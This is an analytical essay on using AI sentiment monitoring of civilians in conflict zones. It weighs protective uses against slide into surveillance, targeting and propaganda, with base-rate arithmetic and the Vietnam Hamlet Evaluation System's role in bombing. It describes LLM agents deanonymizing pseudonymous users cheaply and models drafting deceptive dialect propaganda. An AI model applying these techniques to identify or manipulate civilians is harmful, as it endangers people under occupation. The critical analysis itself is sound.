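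Lewis and Ilachinski are pessimistic about this step. They do not see armed forces acquiring technology to protect civilians, although international humanitarian law requires feasible precautions, and they call what remains "a matter of will". Sentiment data might strengthen the case of an officer who already wants to change a tactic, but it seems much less likely to persuade a commander who has accepted the harm to civilians.

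### What has reduced harm

A commander who wants to reduce civilian harm can still choose the wrong remedy. Between 2006 and 2008, forces in Afghanistan introduced measures to protect civilians, but the number of harmful incidents continued to rise. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute this to a misunderstanding of the problem. The military assumed that civilians were dying because they were close to real targets, but about half the time soldiers had mistaken the civilians themselves for the enemy. The military could learn from public anger that it was harming too many people, but not that it had misunderstood the cause.

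Casualty data could reduce harm to civilians. The international force began to record incidents systematically in late 2008, at first to rebut outside allegations. Analysts then looked for patterns in the records, and commanders issued new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year and continued to fall. The analysts later reviewed the figures every month. When several rates rose in January 2011, headquarters changed its operations and the rates fell again.

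These are the strongest results in either report. They did not come from an experiment, so other changes in the war may explain part of the improvement, and CNA was partly judging the effects of its own advice. But the analysts checked the rate of harm as well as the total, which makes it less likely that the improvement came only from less fighting.

That rate is the share of strikes that harm civilians, and sentiment can't easily replace it. Suppose an army carries out 200 strikes one month and harms civilians in 10 of them, a rate of 5%. The next month it carries out 400 and harms civilians in 16, a rate of 4%. Strikes have become less likely to harm civilians, but residents have suffered more and will probably be angrier. A commander who judged a new precaution by the public mood might abandon it even though it was working.

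Responding directly to complaints can also backfire. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few shots harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that this led to a net increase in civilian harm, because soldiers lost one of their few ways to warn approaching drivers. A sentiment map showing anger about warning shots would have supported the mistaken decision.

Public opinion can improve without civilians becoming any safer. One of Dill's interviewees had suspected that an attack was deliberate, but changed his mind after the coalition sent a delegation that seemed unhappy about it. The visit was worthwhile, but it did nothing by itself to prevent another attack. An army that judges its officers by sentiment scores gives them a reason to prefer apologies or propaganda to difficult changes in tactics.

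Neither CNA nor UNIDIR attributes any of the reductions it describes to sentiment monitoring. A convincing test would give the maps to commanders in randomly chosen districts and compare civilian harm per operation there with that in the other districts. Without such evidence, the protective benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

### Peacekeepers, aid agencies and peace negotiators

Peacekeepers and aid agencies may be better placed than armies to use sentiment data, because their job is to protect or help civilians. They can also often respond in ways that do little damage if the data are wrong.

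False alarms are common in early warning. Suppose violence will break out next month in five of 100 districts. A sharp rise in fear precedes four of the five outbreaks, but also occurs in 19 of the 95 districts that stay calm. A peacekeeping mission that responds to every rise will send extra patrols to 23 districts, only four of which will have an outbreak. This could be a reasonable use of the mission's time if patrols are available and residents welcome them.

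Reports of specific events are often easier to act on than a change in mood. After Kenya's disputed presidential election in 2007, the Ushahidi platform mapped eyewitness reports of violence that people sent by email or text message. A patrol knows where to go if a report places an attack at a particular junction. However, fear can rise before any attack, so monitoring sentiment can give earlier warning if it is accurate.

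An accurate warning of hostility could prevent an attack on aid agencies' staff. Insecurity Insight's monitoring in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, gives agencies a chance to answer a rumour or postpone a visit. A false warning can also cause harm, because families may not get the food or medicine they were expecting. An agency would therefore do well to ask its local staff and community leaders before cancelling anything because of Facebook comments, some of which may come from people who live far away.

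Other projects aim to help end wars. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) reports that the UN has used language software in Libya and Yemen to analyse opinions and questions that people submitted online, in order to find points of agreement between groups and make peace talks more inclusive. Asking people for their views avoids much of the intrusion of monitoring them. Any reduction in violence would depend on whether the talks succeeded.

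The same investigation describes a less successful attempt. The UN Development Programme paid $113,000 to CulturePulse, a company that claims its models can link people's personalities and emotions to events such as conflict. One of its founders has claimed 95% accuracy in "managing future outcomes by predicting human behaviour". The agency called the contract an exploratory exercise, denied using the company's technology and said the war had kept the analysis from progressing.

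Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Bureau that inferring what people feel from their language is "pseudoscience". Her objection is strong against any claim to know an individual's inner state, but weaker against a count of people who say they are afraid to use a certain road, because the count only requires a program to interpret what they wrote correctly.

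Project Didi, an Israeli startup, looks for shifts in sentiment about peace. It is based on the political scientist I. William Zartman's theory of "ripeness", according to which negotiations are more likely to succeed at certain moments. In Didi's version, both sides have to lose confidence that they can win, and both have to see a way out at about the same time. The project began with a language model trained on text from the years before the Good Friday Agreement, which ended most of the fighting in Northern Ireland. Its developers then adapted the model to Israeli and Palestinian news.

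In December 2024, the Palestinian part was not yet in use. Shawn Guttman, Didi's founder, told the Bureau that language models worked better in Hebrew than in Arabic and that the project had not been able to gather as much Palestinian material. The Hague's *The ‘ripeness theory’ to promote peace in Israel and Palestine by Didi*, an undated promotional article, describes a later version that draws on 60 Hebrew-language Israeli outlets and 30 Arabic-language Palestinian sources. Better language models will help with Arabic, but they can't make up for reporting that was never published. The war in Gaza has killed more Palestinian journalists and media workers than any other modern conflict has killed.

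Even with equal coverage, Didi would measure what news organisations publish, which may differ from what the public thinks. One past peace process is also very little evidence for learning what ripeness looks like. Some critics object to the theory itself because people exhausted by war may accept a bad agreement that leaves the war's causes in place.

Guttman says that Didi shows activists and others when dialogue might be possible, but does not predict peace. The Living Library reports that Israeli grassroots groups already use Didi's data to choose media outlets and time protests, while its use by negotiators is still a hope. Helping activists schedule protests does not show that Didi reduces civilian deaths.

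### Methods that need less data

Casualty tracking has the best record and requires no information about anyone's opinions. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis describe a unit that Ukraine's armed forces set up in 2018 to investigate civilian harm. It found that certain mortars were causing a disproportionate number of casualties, partly because officers could fire them with approval from a lower level than other artillery required. The army then raised the required level of approval. A sentiment map could not have revealed the approval rule, though it might have shown anger where the mortars landed. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis give no figure for the effect of the change.

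Tracking depends on learning about incidents. The African Union's tracking cell in Somalia, set up in 2012, collects information from hospitals, aid organisations, civilians and the media as well as from its own forces. Tracking still involves sensitive records, since a witness who reports a killing may be in danger. But it involves far fewer of these records than a system that collects everyone's posts, and each concerns a particular incident.

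Complaint lines let civilians decide what to disclose. In 2024 the Dutch defence ministry opened one for civilians and organisations to report suspected harm from operations involving Dutch forces. By August 2025 the Netherlands had completed assessments of reported incidents in Afghanistan, Gaza, Iraq and Syria. People who fear an army may not want to give it their names, so some will complain only if an independent organisation takes the report. Civilians also need a reason to think complaining will achieve something. The Somali mission's cell is supposed to advise on payments to victims, but a lack of dedicated funds has made this difficult.

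Sentiment monitoring could show investigators where to look when people are too frightened or cut off to complain. It would need only a sentiment figure for each district, which investigators could follow up through hospitals and local organisations. This is probably its most defensible protective use, because people who can check the facts would still judge what happened.

Surveys and organised discussions are better for learning what people want. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that brought together more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate discussions, then a joint one. Language models helped process the discussions, and a ranking method favoured statements that appealed across the groups.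 At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders.

These people already worked for peace, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The project's partner, the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), has since tried to learn more about wider opinion. Its *AI Pulse* describes a representative survey of the Israeli public in February 2025, which found strong support for values such as "Human Life" and "Peace". ALLMEP planned to extend the work to Palestinian society, where the war makes a representative survey harder.

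## How does it become surveillance or targeting?

An army with a weekly map of public anger can use it against the people it describes in five ways. It can open the individual records behind the map, ask the software to name the angry people, link the results to location, contact or identity data, treat whole villages as hostile, or pass the data to another agency. Some of these steps require new data and the agreement of several organisations, while others take one analyst a few seconds. The army can also use the map for propaganda, which can harm people without identifying any of them.

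### From a percentage to a list of names

Officers often open the records to answer a sensible question. If 60% of a district's posts are hostile, an officer needs to know whether residents object to night raids or to the price of bread, and the obvious way to find out is to read some of the posts. The same screen may show who wrote them. Only the permissions to see the records have to change, and a system administrator usually makes that change on a commander's orders. No change is needed if analysts had full access from the start.

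Machine translation can give more people access to intercepted conversations. +972 Magazine reports that Israeli commanders in the West Bank can read intercepted Arabic conversations in Hebrew without going through Unit 8200's language centres. This saves time, but specialists there might have recognised a remark as a joke or asked why a commander wanted to read it.

An analyst needs only a new query to get a list of people instead of a percentage. An analyst who has been asking an LLM what share of messages express anger at the army can ask it to list the accounts that sent those messages. With an older classifier, the analyst can get much the same list by sorting the stored messages by label. The analyst can decide to do this alone unless the system blocks such requests or a supervisor reviews them.

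To identify and find the person behind an account name, soldiers need a second dataset that shares something with the first, such as a phone number or a time and place. A phone company, a population registry or another intelligence unit has to supply it, so joining data usually requires more people to agree than running a query does. Sometimes a military can buy the data without their agreement. Privacy International's *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech* reports that the US military bought location data from brokers who had gathered it from phone apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

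Removing names from messages offers less protection than it used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised what each person had written, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to LLM agents that could search the web. The agents correctly identified 226 people (67%), and when they named someone, they were right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

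Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms. A farmer in a war zone probably has a smaller public profile than a programmer on LinkedIn. But an army may have phone location records, which the agents did not have. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

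Contact data also brings in people who said nothing. If 1,000 flagged people each have 30 contacts and none overlap, linking their call records adds 30,000 people to the files.

The more data an army combines, the more likely it is to find something suspicious about an innocent person. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains that as a system monitors more attributes, more innocent people match several of them by chance. Suppose an army flags anyone who shows at least three warning signs, such as owning two phones or visiting a certain café. If an innocent person has a 5% chance of showing each sign, independently of the others, the army will flag about 1.2% of innocent people when it checks ten signs and about 7.5% when it checks twenty.

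### Why most people on the list would be innocent

Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 adults in an occupied region are planning violence. A model identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

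Only 800 of the 20,780 flagged people are planning violence, a precision of about 4%. An army that detained everyone on the list would hold about 25 innocent people for each person planning violence, and it would miss another 200 people who are planning it.

The reason is that planned violence is rare. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, sets out how precision depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of people who are planning violence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the model is to flag one of them than to flag anyone else:

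precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (1 / likelihood ratio))

In the example, the base rate is 0.001 and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, so the precision is 1 / (1 + 999 / 40), or about 4%. For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999. A model that caught 800 of the people planning violence would have to wrongly flag no more than about 800 of the other 999,000 people.

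A ratio of 40 is generous. Pollanen estimates that the tools US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial have ratios of about 2 to 6. With a ratio of 6, a model that caught 80% of the people planning violence would wrongly flag about 133,000 others. The comparison is rough because courts and armies use different data, but there is little reason to think intentions are easier to infer from private conversations than from criminal records.

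Adjusting the scores afterwards can correct them, so that a flagged person's score shows the true 4% chance that they are planning violence. But it leaves everyone in the same order of risk, so the model is no better at telling people who are planning violence from people who aren't.

Watching a community more closely can make risk tools less precise. Many of these tools count recorded incidents, and people whom police or soldiers stop more often accumulate more of them, whether or not they are dangerous. Pollanen proves that, for a simplified tool of this kind, the best achievable precision is lower in a heavily policed group even when its members are no more violent than other people. The proof assumes that the extra policing adds incidents only to the records of nonviolent people. The gap narrows if it also adds incidents to the records of violent people.

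An official could check each name before anyone acts on it, as EU law requires for automated screening of air passengers. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that this screening would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. Checks help if the official has other evidence to consult. In the example, spending half an hour on each of the 20,780 files would take more than 10,000 hours. An official who saw only the messages that triggered the flags would also have little basis for clearing anyone.

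### Why the same model can still measure mood

A model with these error rates could measure the population's anger well. Suppose 300,000 of the million adults are angry at the army. The model flags 240,000 of them and 14,000 others, or 25.4% of the adults. Correcting for classifier error raises the estimate to the true figure of 30%.

This works mainly because anger is common. The model couldn't reliably estimate the share of people planning violence, even though that is also an aggregate. If it wrongly flagged 2.1% of the people who weren't planning violence, an analyst who assumed 2% would estimate that about 2,300 people were planning it, when the true number was 1,000.

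A list of angry people would also be fairly accurate, since about 94% of the people on it would be angry. But even if it included all 1,000 people planning violence, they would make up only 0.4% of its 254,000 names. An army could still be tempted to trust it as a list of threats because it identifies angry people accurately.

Explicit statements of violent intent are also weak evidence. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2021), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who expressed an intention to commit violence for a cause went on to do so. People who do act on radical views may do so in ways other than violence, such as fundraising, spreading propaganda or running for office (*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings*).

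*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, includes radical attitudes among the factors most strongly related to radical behaviour. But a list of suspects based on their attitudes can still be very inaccurate. If 10% of the million adults held radical views and were twenty times as likely as everyone else to plan violence, fewer than 1% of those with radical views would be planning any.

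The most dangerous people may also post fewer warning signs of violence. *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, compares the two groups' posts. The non-violent group's posts contained 277 signs of preparing for violence or urging others towards it, compared with 157 in the violent group's. The violent group did use more extremist symbols and slogans (61 instances against 21). One possible explanation for the violent group's fewer warning signs is that its members hid their views because they expected the police to be watching.

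The study covered only one political movement, so the same pattern may not hold among civilians under occupation. But people would have at least as much reason to keep quiet where an army arrests them for angry speech. If they stopped posting, the army would lose much of the information that made its map useful.

### Treating a village as hostile

During the Vietnam War, US forces scored individual hamlets. Scoring places from messages is technically simple. An analyst groups the messages by village, calculates the share that is hostile, and marks villages above a chosen cut-off red. Commanders then make the important decision about what soldiers do in a red village. They might send someone to ask what is wrong, order house searches, or demand less evidence before an attack.

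If 60% of the 500 adults in a village are hostile, the other 200 are not, and many of the children are not either. If one in a hundred of the hostile adults is planning violence, a cordon around the village punishes 497 adults for what the other three are planning.

The score may rest on very few posts. If a village produced only twelve and eight were hostile, the map would show 67%. Even if those posts came from twelve randomly chosen residents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%.

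Group harm happens when people suffer because of a figure about their group, even though nobody has identified them individually, so removing names does not prevent it. *Group-Privacy Threats for Geodata in the Humanitarian Context* (Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "demographically identifiable information" for data, including aggregates, that someone could use to classify, identify or track a group by its religion, ethnicity, location or another shared trait. A hostility score for a village fits this definition. Someone who compares the score with a map of where an ethnic minority lives can treat it as a measure of that minority's hostility.

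Location makes such combinations easy, because analysts can match almost any two maps. Masinde and colleagues describe a project that used satellite images to follow the conflict in Sudan. Analysts identified military vehicles by their size and settlements by their clusters of houses, then shared their findings in near-real time. The project had humanitarian aims, but it may have given the combatants current intelligence.

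Aid organisations face this problem with much of their ordinary data. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* warns that survey results and maps can put people at risk without identifying them. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, mostly handles non-personal data of this kind. The location of a clinic, for example, is harmless after an earthquake but can expose patients and staff to attack during a war.

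Better measurement doesn't necessarily reduce harm to groups. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) points out that greater confidence that a group has some attribute may be enough to cause harm. An army that is unsure of a village's sentiment might send someone to ask questions, but it might send soldiers if it trusts its estimate. Aid agencies can also harm a whole village if they cancel its food delivery over a few hostile comments.

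### Passing data on

Transferring data to another agency or army may take no more than copying a file or creating a login. Senior people on both sides, such as ministers or the heads of the two organisations, are usually involved in the decision, though a broad sharing agreement can leave individual transfers to junior staff. The recipient may have a different purpose and know less about the data. If the file rates a village as 60% hostile but omits the warning that the software misreads the local dialect, the recipient cannot correct for the error.

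Involving private companies creates more points at which data can leave the UN's control. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* (Pauwels, 2020) describes how UN conflict prevention staff get analysis tools from contractors and can also acquire data through partnerships with phone companies, data brokers and social media platforms. Governments and businesses may want what the UN learns about a population's behaviour.

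Even the suspicion of a data transfer can endanger people. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, works with local partners who enter aid recipients' biometric data into its database. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* describes the reaction when the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analysis company with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans and retaliate. The agency said Palantir had no access to personal data, but this didn't remove the danger, because the workers' safety depended on what the government believed.

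### Function creep

Misuse can begin without anyone deciding on it, through function creep, which is the gradual use of data or a system for purposes other than the one it was collected or built for. In an abstract on The Living Library, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argues that function creep differs from ordinary innovation because the system's proper activity becomes a different kind of activity, too gradually for people to notice at the time.

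Commanders might first use a sentiment map to decide where to investigate complaints. A few months later, they send extra patrols to the districts marked red, and an officer asks for the angriest posts so that the patrols know what to expect. Someone then adds the account names to the weekly briefing. Each change is small, and nobody proposes turning a protective system into a list of suspects. According to Longo, such changes can become permanent when what an interface displays most prominently gradually comes to define how people are supposed to do the work, and then becomes part of training and procedures.

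Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. On this view, developers build such systems to be repurposed, and calling each new use a deviation falsely suggests that someone had the system under control. The objection is persuasive for an LLM, which can follow almost any instruction, but less so for a system that stores only district percentages, because some new uses would require its owners to collect new data.

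Public opposition may not stop function creep either. EU rules on passenger screening were written for air travel, and Belgium has extended them to sea travel. When Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, respondents on average tolerated the wrongful flagging of 14.7% of air passengers and 9.7% of sea passengers. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, so people elsewhere might accept less. But the researchers also question how well people take account of privacy harms to others. And residents of an occupied town usually have no vote on how the army uses their data.

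### Propaganda

Monitoring software can also help write propaganda, which does not require identifying individuals. Privacy International notes that language models trained on an adversary's dialects can be used both to gauge public reaction and to influence discussion on social media. A model that summarises residents' complaints can also draft different versions of a message in their dialect, and its operators can use the next week's sentiment map to estimate which version worked.

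Some of these messages, such as an honest warning about a mined road, may be useful to residents. The harm comes from deceiving people, for example by impersonating their neighbours or exploiting a fear that the monitoring revealed. Fake posts can also distort the map. If residents write 1,000 posts, 600 of them hostile, and the army adds 500 friendly ones from fake accounts, the measured hostile share falls from 60% to 40%. A commander who doesn't know about the fake accounts might conclude that the night raids are no longer causing resentment.

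### Is the tool or the policy to blame?

Defenders of monitoring can reply that commanders, not maps, decide whether to detain people. An army that wants to persecute civilians can do it without AI, so a ban on language models wouldn't prevent it. Former soldiers of Unit 8200, for example, testified more than a decade ago that they had monitored civilians with no connection to militants to find material for blackmail, according to +972 Magazine.

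The reply is weaker when the tool determines how many people must cooperate in the misuse and how much it costs. Lermen and colleagues argue that LLMs threaten anonymity mainly by making identification cheap, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues. At $1 to $4 per attempt, trying to identify all 20,780 people flagged in the earlier example would cost about $21,000 to $83,000. Identifying them by hand would take a large team of investigators, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

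What the army needs for each use also depends on what data it has stored. The table compares an army that has kept individual records with one that has kept only figures for each district.

| Use | With individual records | With district figures only |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what individuals said | Permission to open the records | New collection |
| Listing angry people | A new query | New collection |
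| Joining to location, contact or identity data | A second dataset and sometimes matching software | Can describe districts but not people |
| Scoring places as hostile | A new query and a cut-off | A cut-off |
| Passing data to another agency | A file transfer or login | The same, but with no records of individuals |
| Propaganda | A way to send messages | The same |

Only joining always requires new data. If the army has kept the records, it can read them, list people and score villages with the software it already has, so a written policy may be all that prevents it from doing so. That policy can change overnight when a new commander arrives or after an attack, while the records remain. Keeping them therefore helps determine what later commanders will be able to do.

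The defenders are mostly right about village scores and propaganda. Any map detailed enough to show a commander where soldiers are frightening civilians can also show where the army is unpopular, so the commander decides which way to use it.

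## What did US forces do with data on civilian attitudes?

The best evidence of how an army uses a score for every village comes from the Vietnam War. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated the security of hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. Air Force planners used the rating as one factor in deciding where to send bombers. A computer rounded each score before planners saw it, which later allowed researchers to estimate the bombing's effects.

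### From 169 answers to one number

At first, US advisers graded each hamlet in their district from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match actual conditions, so the US government hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective measure. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) uses declassified files to reconstruct how this measure worked. From July 1969, advisers and South Vietnamese officials visited hamlets, interviewed residents and answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. They collected no data on hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

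The resulting score covered much more than sentiment. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) includes a diagram of the score's components, which include enemy military presence, law enforcement, public health, education and land tenure. None is labelled as a measure of what residents thought, although "political mobilization" comes close. The system is therefore better evidence about scoring places in general than about sentiment maps.

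The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group using Bayes's rule, a formula for updating probabilities from new evidence. It first treated all five grades as equally likely, then adjusted their probabilities after each answer based on how often military officers expected that answer in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on.

Suppose officers expected insurgents to enter 5% of A hamlets at night in a given month, 10% of B hamlets, 30% of C hamlets, 60% of D hamlets and 95% of E hamlets. If insurgents did enter a particular hamlet, the probability that it was an A would fall from 20% to 2.5%, and the probability that it was an E would rise from 20% to 47.5%. The computer counted an A as five points and an E as one, and calculated the expected number of points. In this example, the result would be 1.85, which rounds to 2.

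The computer then combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one whole number was left. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 became a 4. A hamlet could therefore drop a full grade because one component score was 4.49 instead of 4.51. Planners received only the final number for each hamlet.

The expected frequencies were partly guesswork. For one group of questions, the designers sent field officers a survey telling them they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Dell and Querubin found that large changes in the score corresponded to changes in security. But planners could not tell whether a hamlet rated C had barely missed a B or barely avoided a D.

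US forces relied on the score partly because the air war had grown so large. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to assign a mission, but the military simplified this process as the number of missions grew. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not made in response to real-time intelligence. Corps commanders planned most attacks in advance under a quota, and also considered enemy movements and the position of friendly troops.

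The rules of engagement made it easier to treat a whole village as hostile, because they let US forces attack it if they thought its residents were giving the insurgents food or intelligence. A South Vietnamese official was supposed to approve the attack "whenever possible". One leaflet US forces dropped on the countryside showed a bombed village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this", although unarmed residents could not easily make armed insurgents leave.

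### What happened on either side of the rounding line

Planners tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already strong, so comparing bombed hamlets with others would not show what bombing did. Dell and Querubin instead compared hamlets just above and just below the lines between grades, where conditions were nearly the same but rounding led to different scores.

This required the unrounded scores, which the computer had never printed or saved. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from the original answers and probability tables. The answers survived on data tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM, and Dell and Querubin found the tables among uncatalogued papers at a US Army base.

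Hamlets just below a line came under fire more often. In the following quarter, air or artillery strikes hit near their populated areas in 5.4 percentage points more of the months, compared with an average of 28% for the sample. The size of the gap depended on the grade:

| Line between grades | Monthly chance of a strike just above the line | Monthly chance just below it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | about 5% | about 10% |
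| B and C | about 25% | about 30% |
| C and D | about 50% | about 50% |
| D and E | about 55% | nearly 75% |

The last row is the least certain, because only 3% of the observations were near that line. The records combine air strikes with artillery fire, but Dell and Querubin attribute the difference mainly to aircraft because they found no immediate effect of the score on ground operations.

Dell and Querubin tested whether hamlets just below a line were bombed more for some reason other than their scores. They used scores from 1969, when the system was a pilot and planners never received the scores the computer calculated. The gap in bombing did not appear that year, as it should have if something other than the score explained it. Before they were scored, hamlets on the two sides of a line had also been bombed about equally and were similar in most other respects.

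The bombing appears to have strengthened the insurgency. Dell and Querubin estimate that moving from no strikes to the average level (strikes in about 26% of months until the US withdrawal) raised the chance that a village had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38%. These squads consisted of local people, so fighters arriving from elsewhere cannot alone explain the increase. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 49 percentage points.

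The same amount of bombing also raised the monthly chance of an insurgent attack on local security forces, officials or civilians by 9 percentage points. It lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points and reduced access to primary schools by 16 points. Residents also participated less in noncommunist civic organisations.

The scoring system then made further bombing more likely. Security deteriorated in a bombed hamlet, which lowered its next score and moved it up the list for more strikes. A hamlet could enter this cycle because of a rounding error. A planner who saw its score fall might also have concluded that the hamlet had always been dangerous, even though the strikes had helped make it so.

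The advisers who answered the 169 questions also supplied many of the measures of harm, so those measures may be biased. Advisers could have exaggerated insurgent activity to justify the bombing, or understated it to make the bombing look successful. Separate military records reduce this concern because they show more US operations and attacks near heavily bombed hamlets over the rest of the war.

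The findings apply most clearly to hamlets that planners bombed because of the score. Planners would probably have bombed an important target whatever its score if they had detailed intelligence about it, so the comparison does not measure the effects of those strikes. Evidence from other wars is mixed. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya in which insurgent attacks fell substantially in shelled villages.

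A second comparison in their study is more relevant to attitudes. On one side of a boundary between military regions, the US Marines placed small units in villages and supported development projects, while on the other side the US Army relied more on overwhelming firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer insurgent attacks, and residents there had more favourable views of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The two services may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that less destructive tactics can improve both security and opinion.

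### Could the scoring have been improved?

Jia and colleagues asked whether the US military could have designed a better score with the data it had at the time. They kept the questions and the overall structure, and changed only the tables that combined the components. Their method searched for tables that would lead to better security, economic and civic outcomes, while limiting the risk that some kinds of region would be worse off than under the original system.

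The original score turned out to be too pessimistic and to give too much weight to military factors. The revised tables rated most regions as more secure and gave more weight to economic and social conditions. Since regions with low scores had the highest priority for air strikes, the revision would presumably have helped mainly by reducing the number of bombers sent.

It is hard to know how much to trust this result. The original system always gave the same score to the same set of answers, so the data contain no two regions with identical conditions and different scores. Jia and colleagues had to use a statistical model to predict what would have happened with a different score.

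Studies also disagree about when commanders began using the scores. Jia and colleagues date this to the last quarter of 1969 and measure outcomes in January 1970. Dell and Querubin say planners received no scores in 1969, which seems more likely because they found that the 1969 scores had no effect on bombing. If they are right, the scores could not have influenced the strikes that Jia and colleagues studied, and data from that quarter cannot show what better scores would have changed.

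A larger problem than the score's design is that the study assumes commanders would use a rating of each community to help decide where to bomb, and examines only how to calculate the rating.

### The survey of rural attitudes

The United States and South Vietnam also ran a survey, the Pacification Attitude Analysis System, that came much closer to population sentiment monitoring. "Pacification" was their term for bringing the countryside under government control. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints several Pentagon articles about the survey. Monthly figures begin in January 1970. Up to 100 South Vietnamese interviewers covered 30 to 33 provinces and spoke to about 3,000 people a month, asking most of them about only one topic, either security, politics or development.

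Many of these people would not have known they were taking part in a survey. The interviewers memorised the questions, worked them into a conversation and recorded the answers afterwards in fixed categories. They used a range of cover stories and did not say they worked for the government. The survey therefore lacked the usual advantage of surveys over surveillance, which is that people know they are being questioned.

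Pentagon analysts considered this method probably the only practical way to get frank answers, but acknowledged that villagers would still see the interviewers as strangers and often associate them with the government. The interviewers also had to decide what each person meant, much as a sentiment classifier does, and their own opinions could affect the label. *Implementing the Village System*, a book chapter on South Vietnam's rural policy, describes government inspectors who went into hamlets incognito to ask about taxes, the draft and corruption. The inspectors often heard a great deal of criticism, so concealment may have made villagers more candid, though it also denied them the chance to refuse.

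The survey picked up some national changes. From April to June 1970, when enemy attacks averaged 436 a month, 35% of respondents thought security had improved since the previous month and 21% thought it had worsened. In the last quarter of the year, the figures were 50% and 6%. In August, respondents' predictions for the Senate election ranked the three winning tickets in the correct order.

Local changes were harder to interpret. The analysts found 37 hamlets that interviewers had visited before and after a terrorist incident there or nearby. They expected residents to feel less safe afterwards, but 47% said security had improved and 41% said it had worsened. The analysts could not explain the result. More soldiers may have arrived after the attacks, or residents may have been afraid to complain. A commander who used reports of insecurity to find recent attacks would have missed many of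 these hamlets.

The sample also had serious flaws. In January 1970, C-rated hamlets contained about 26% of the rural population but supplied 51% of the respondents. About two-thirds of respondents were men. Analysts adjusted most later figures to reflect where the rural population lived, but each topic had only about 30 respondents per province each month, too few for reliable local estimates.

It is unclear whether the survey guided military operations. Some of its questions would have been useful for reducing harm to civilians. *Pacification Attitude Analysis Systems*, a set of survey reports by the Pacification Studies Group, the US-run unit that helped develop the system, lists a special section in December 1970 on the "use of supporting arms", which includes artillery and air strikes. Other surveys that year asked about off-duty soldiers who carried weapons. Thayer's articles on the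 survey do not describe any operation that commanders changed in response.

Villagers' low opinion of the National Police was one finding officials could have acted on. Among respondents who had contact with the police, 62% rated them ineffective against the insurgents in the first quarter of 1970 and 64% did in the last quarter. The share who rated them effective also rose, from 11% to 24%, because fewer people withheld an opinion. These figures cannot show whether officials ignored the problem or tried to fix it and failed.

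The results reached people in Washington through Thayer's articles, which first appeared in a monthly Pentagon report sent to military commands, the State Department, the CIA and the White House. In a questionnaire from before the survey began, readers said they used the report mostly for information (42% of uses) or analysis (31%), and less often for policy making (11%).

The survey was also badly suited to choosing targets. Dell and Querubin explain that interviewers questioned 15 people in each of six hamlets per province every month. This sample could reveal a national trend, but it was too small to be a good guide to any particular place or to produce an up-to-date ranking of thousands of hamlets. That made the survey harder to misuse. The Hamlet Evaluation System could produce such a ranking, which helps to explain why it was useful to bombing planners.

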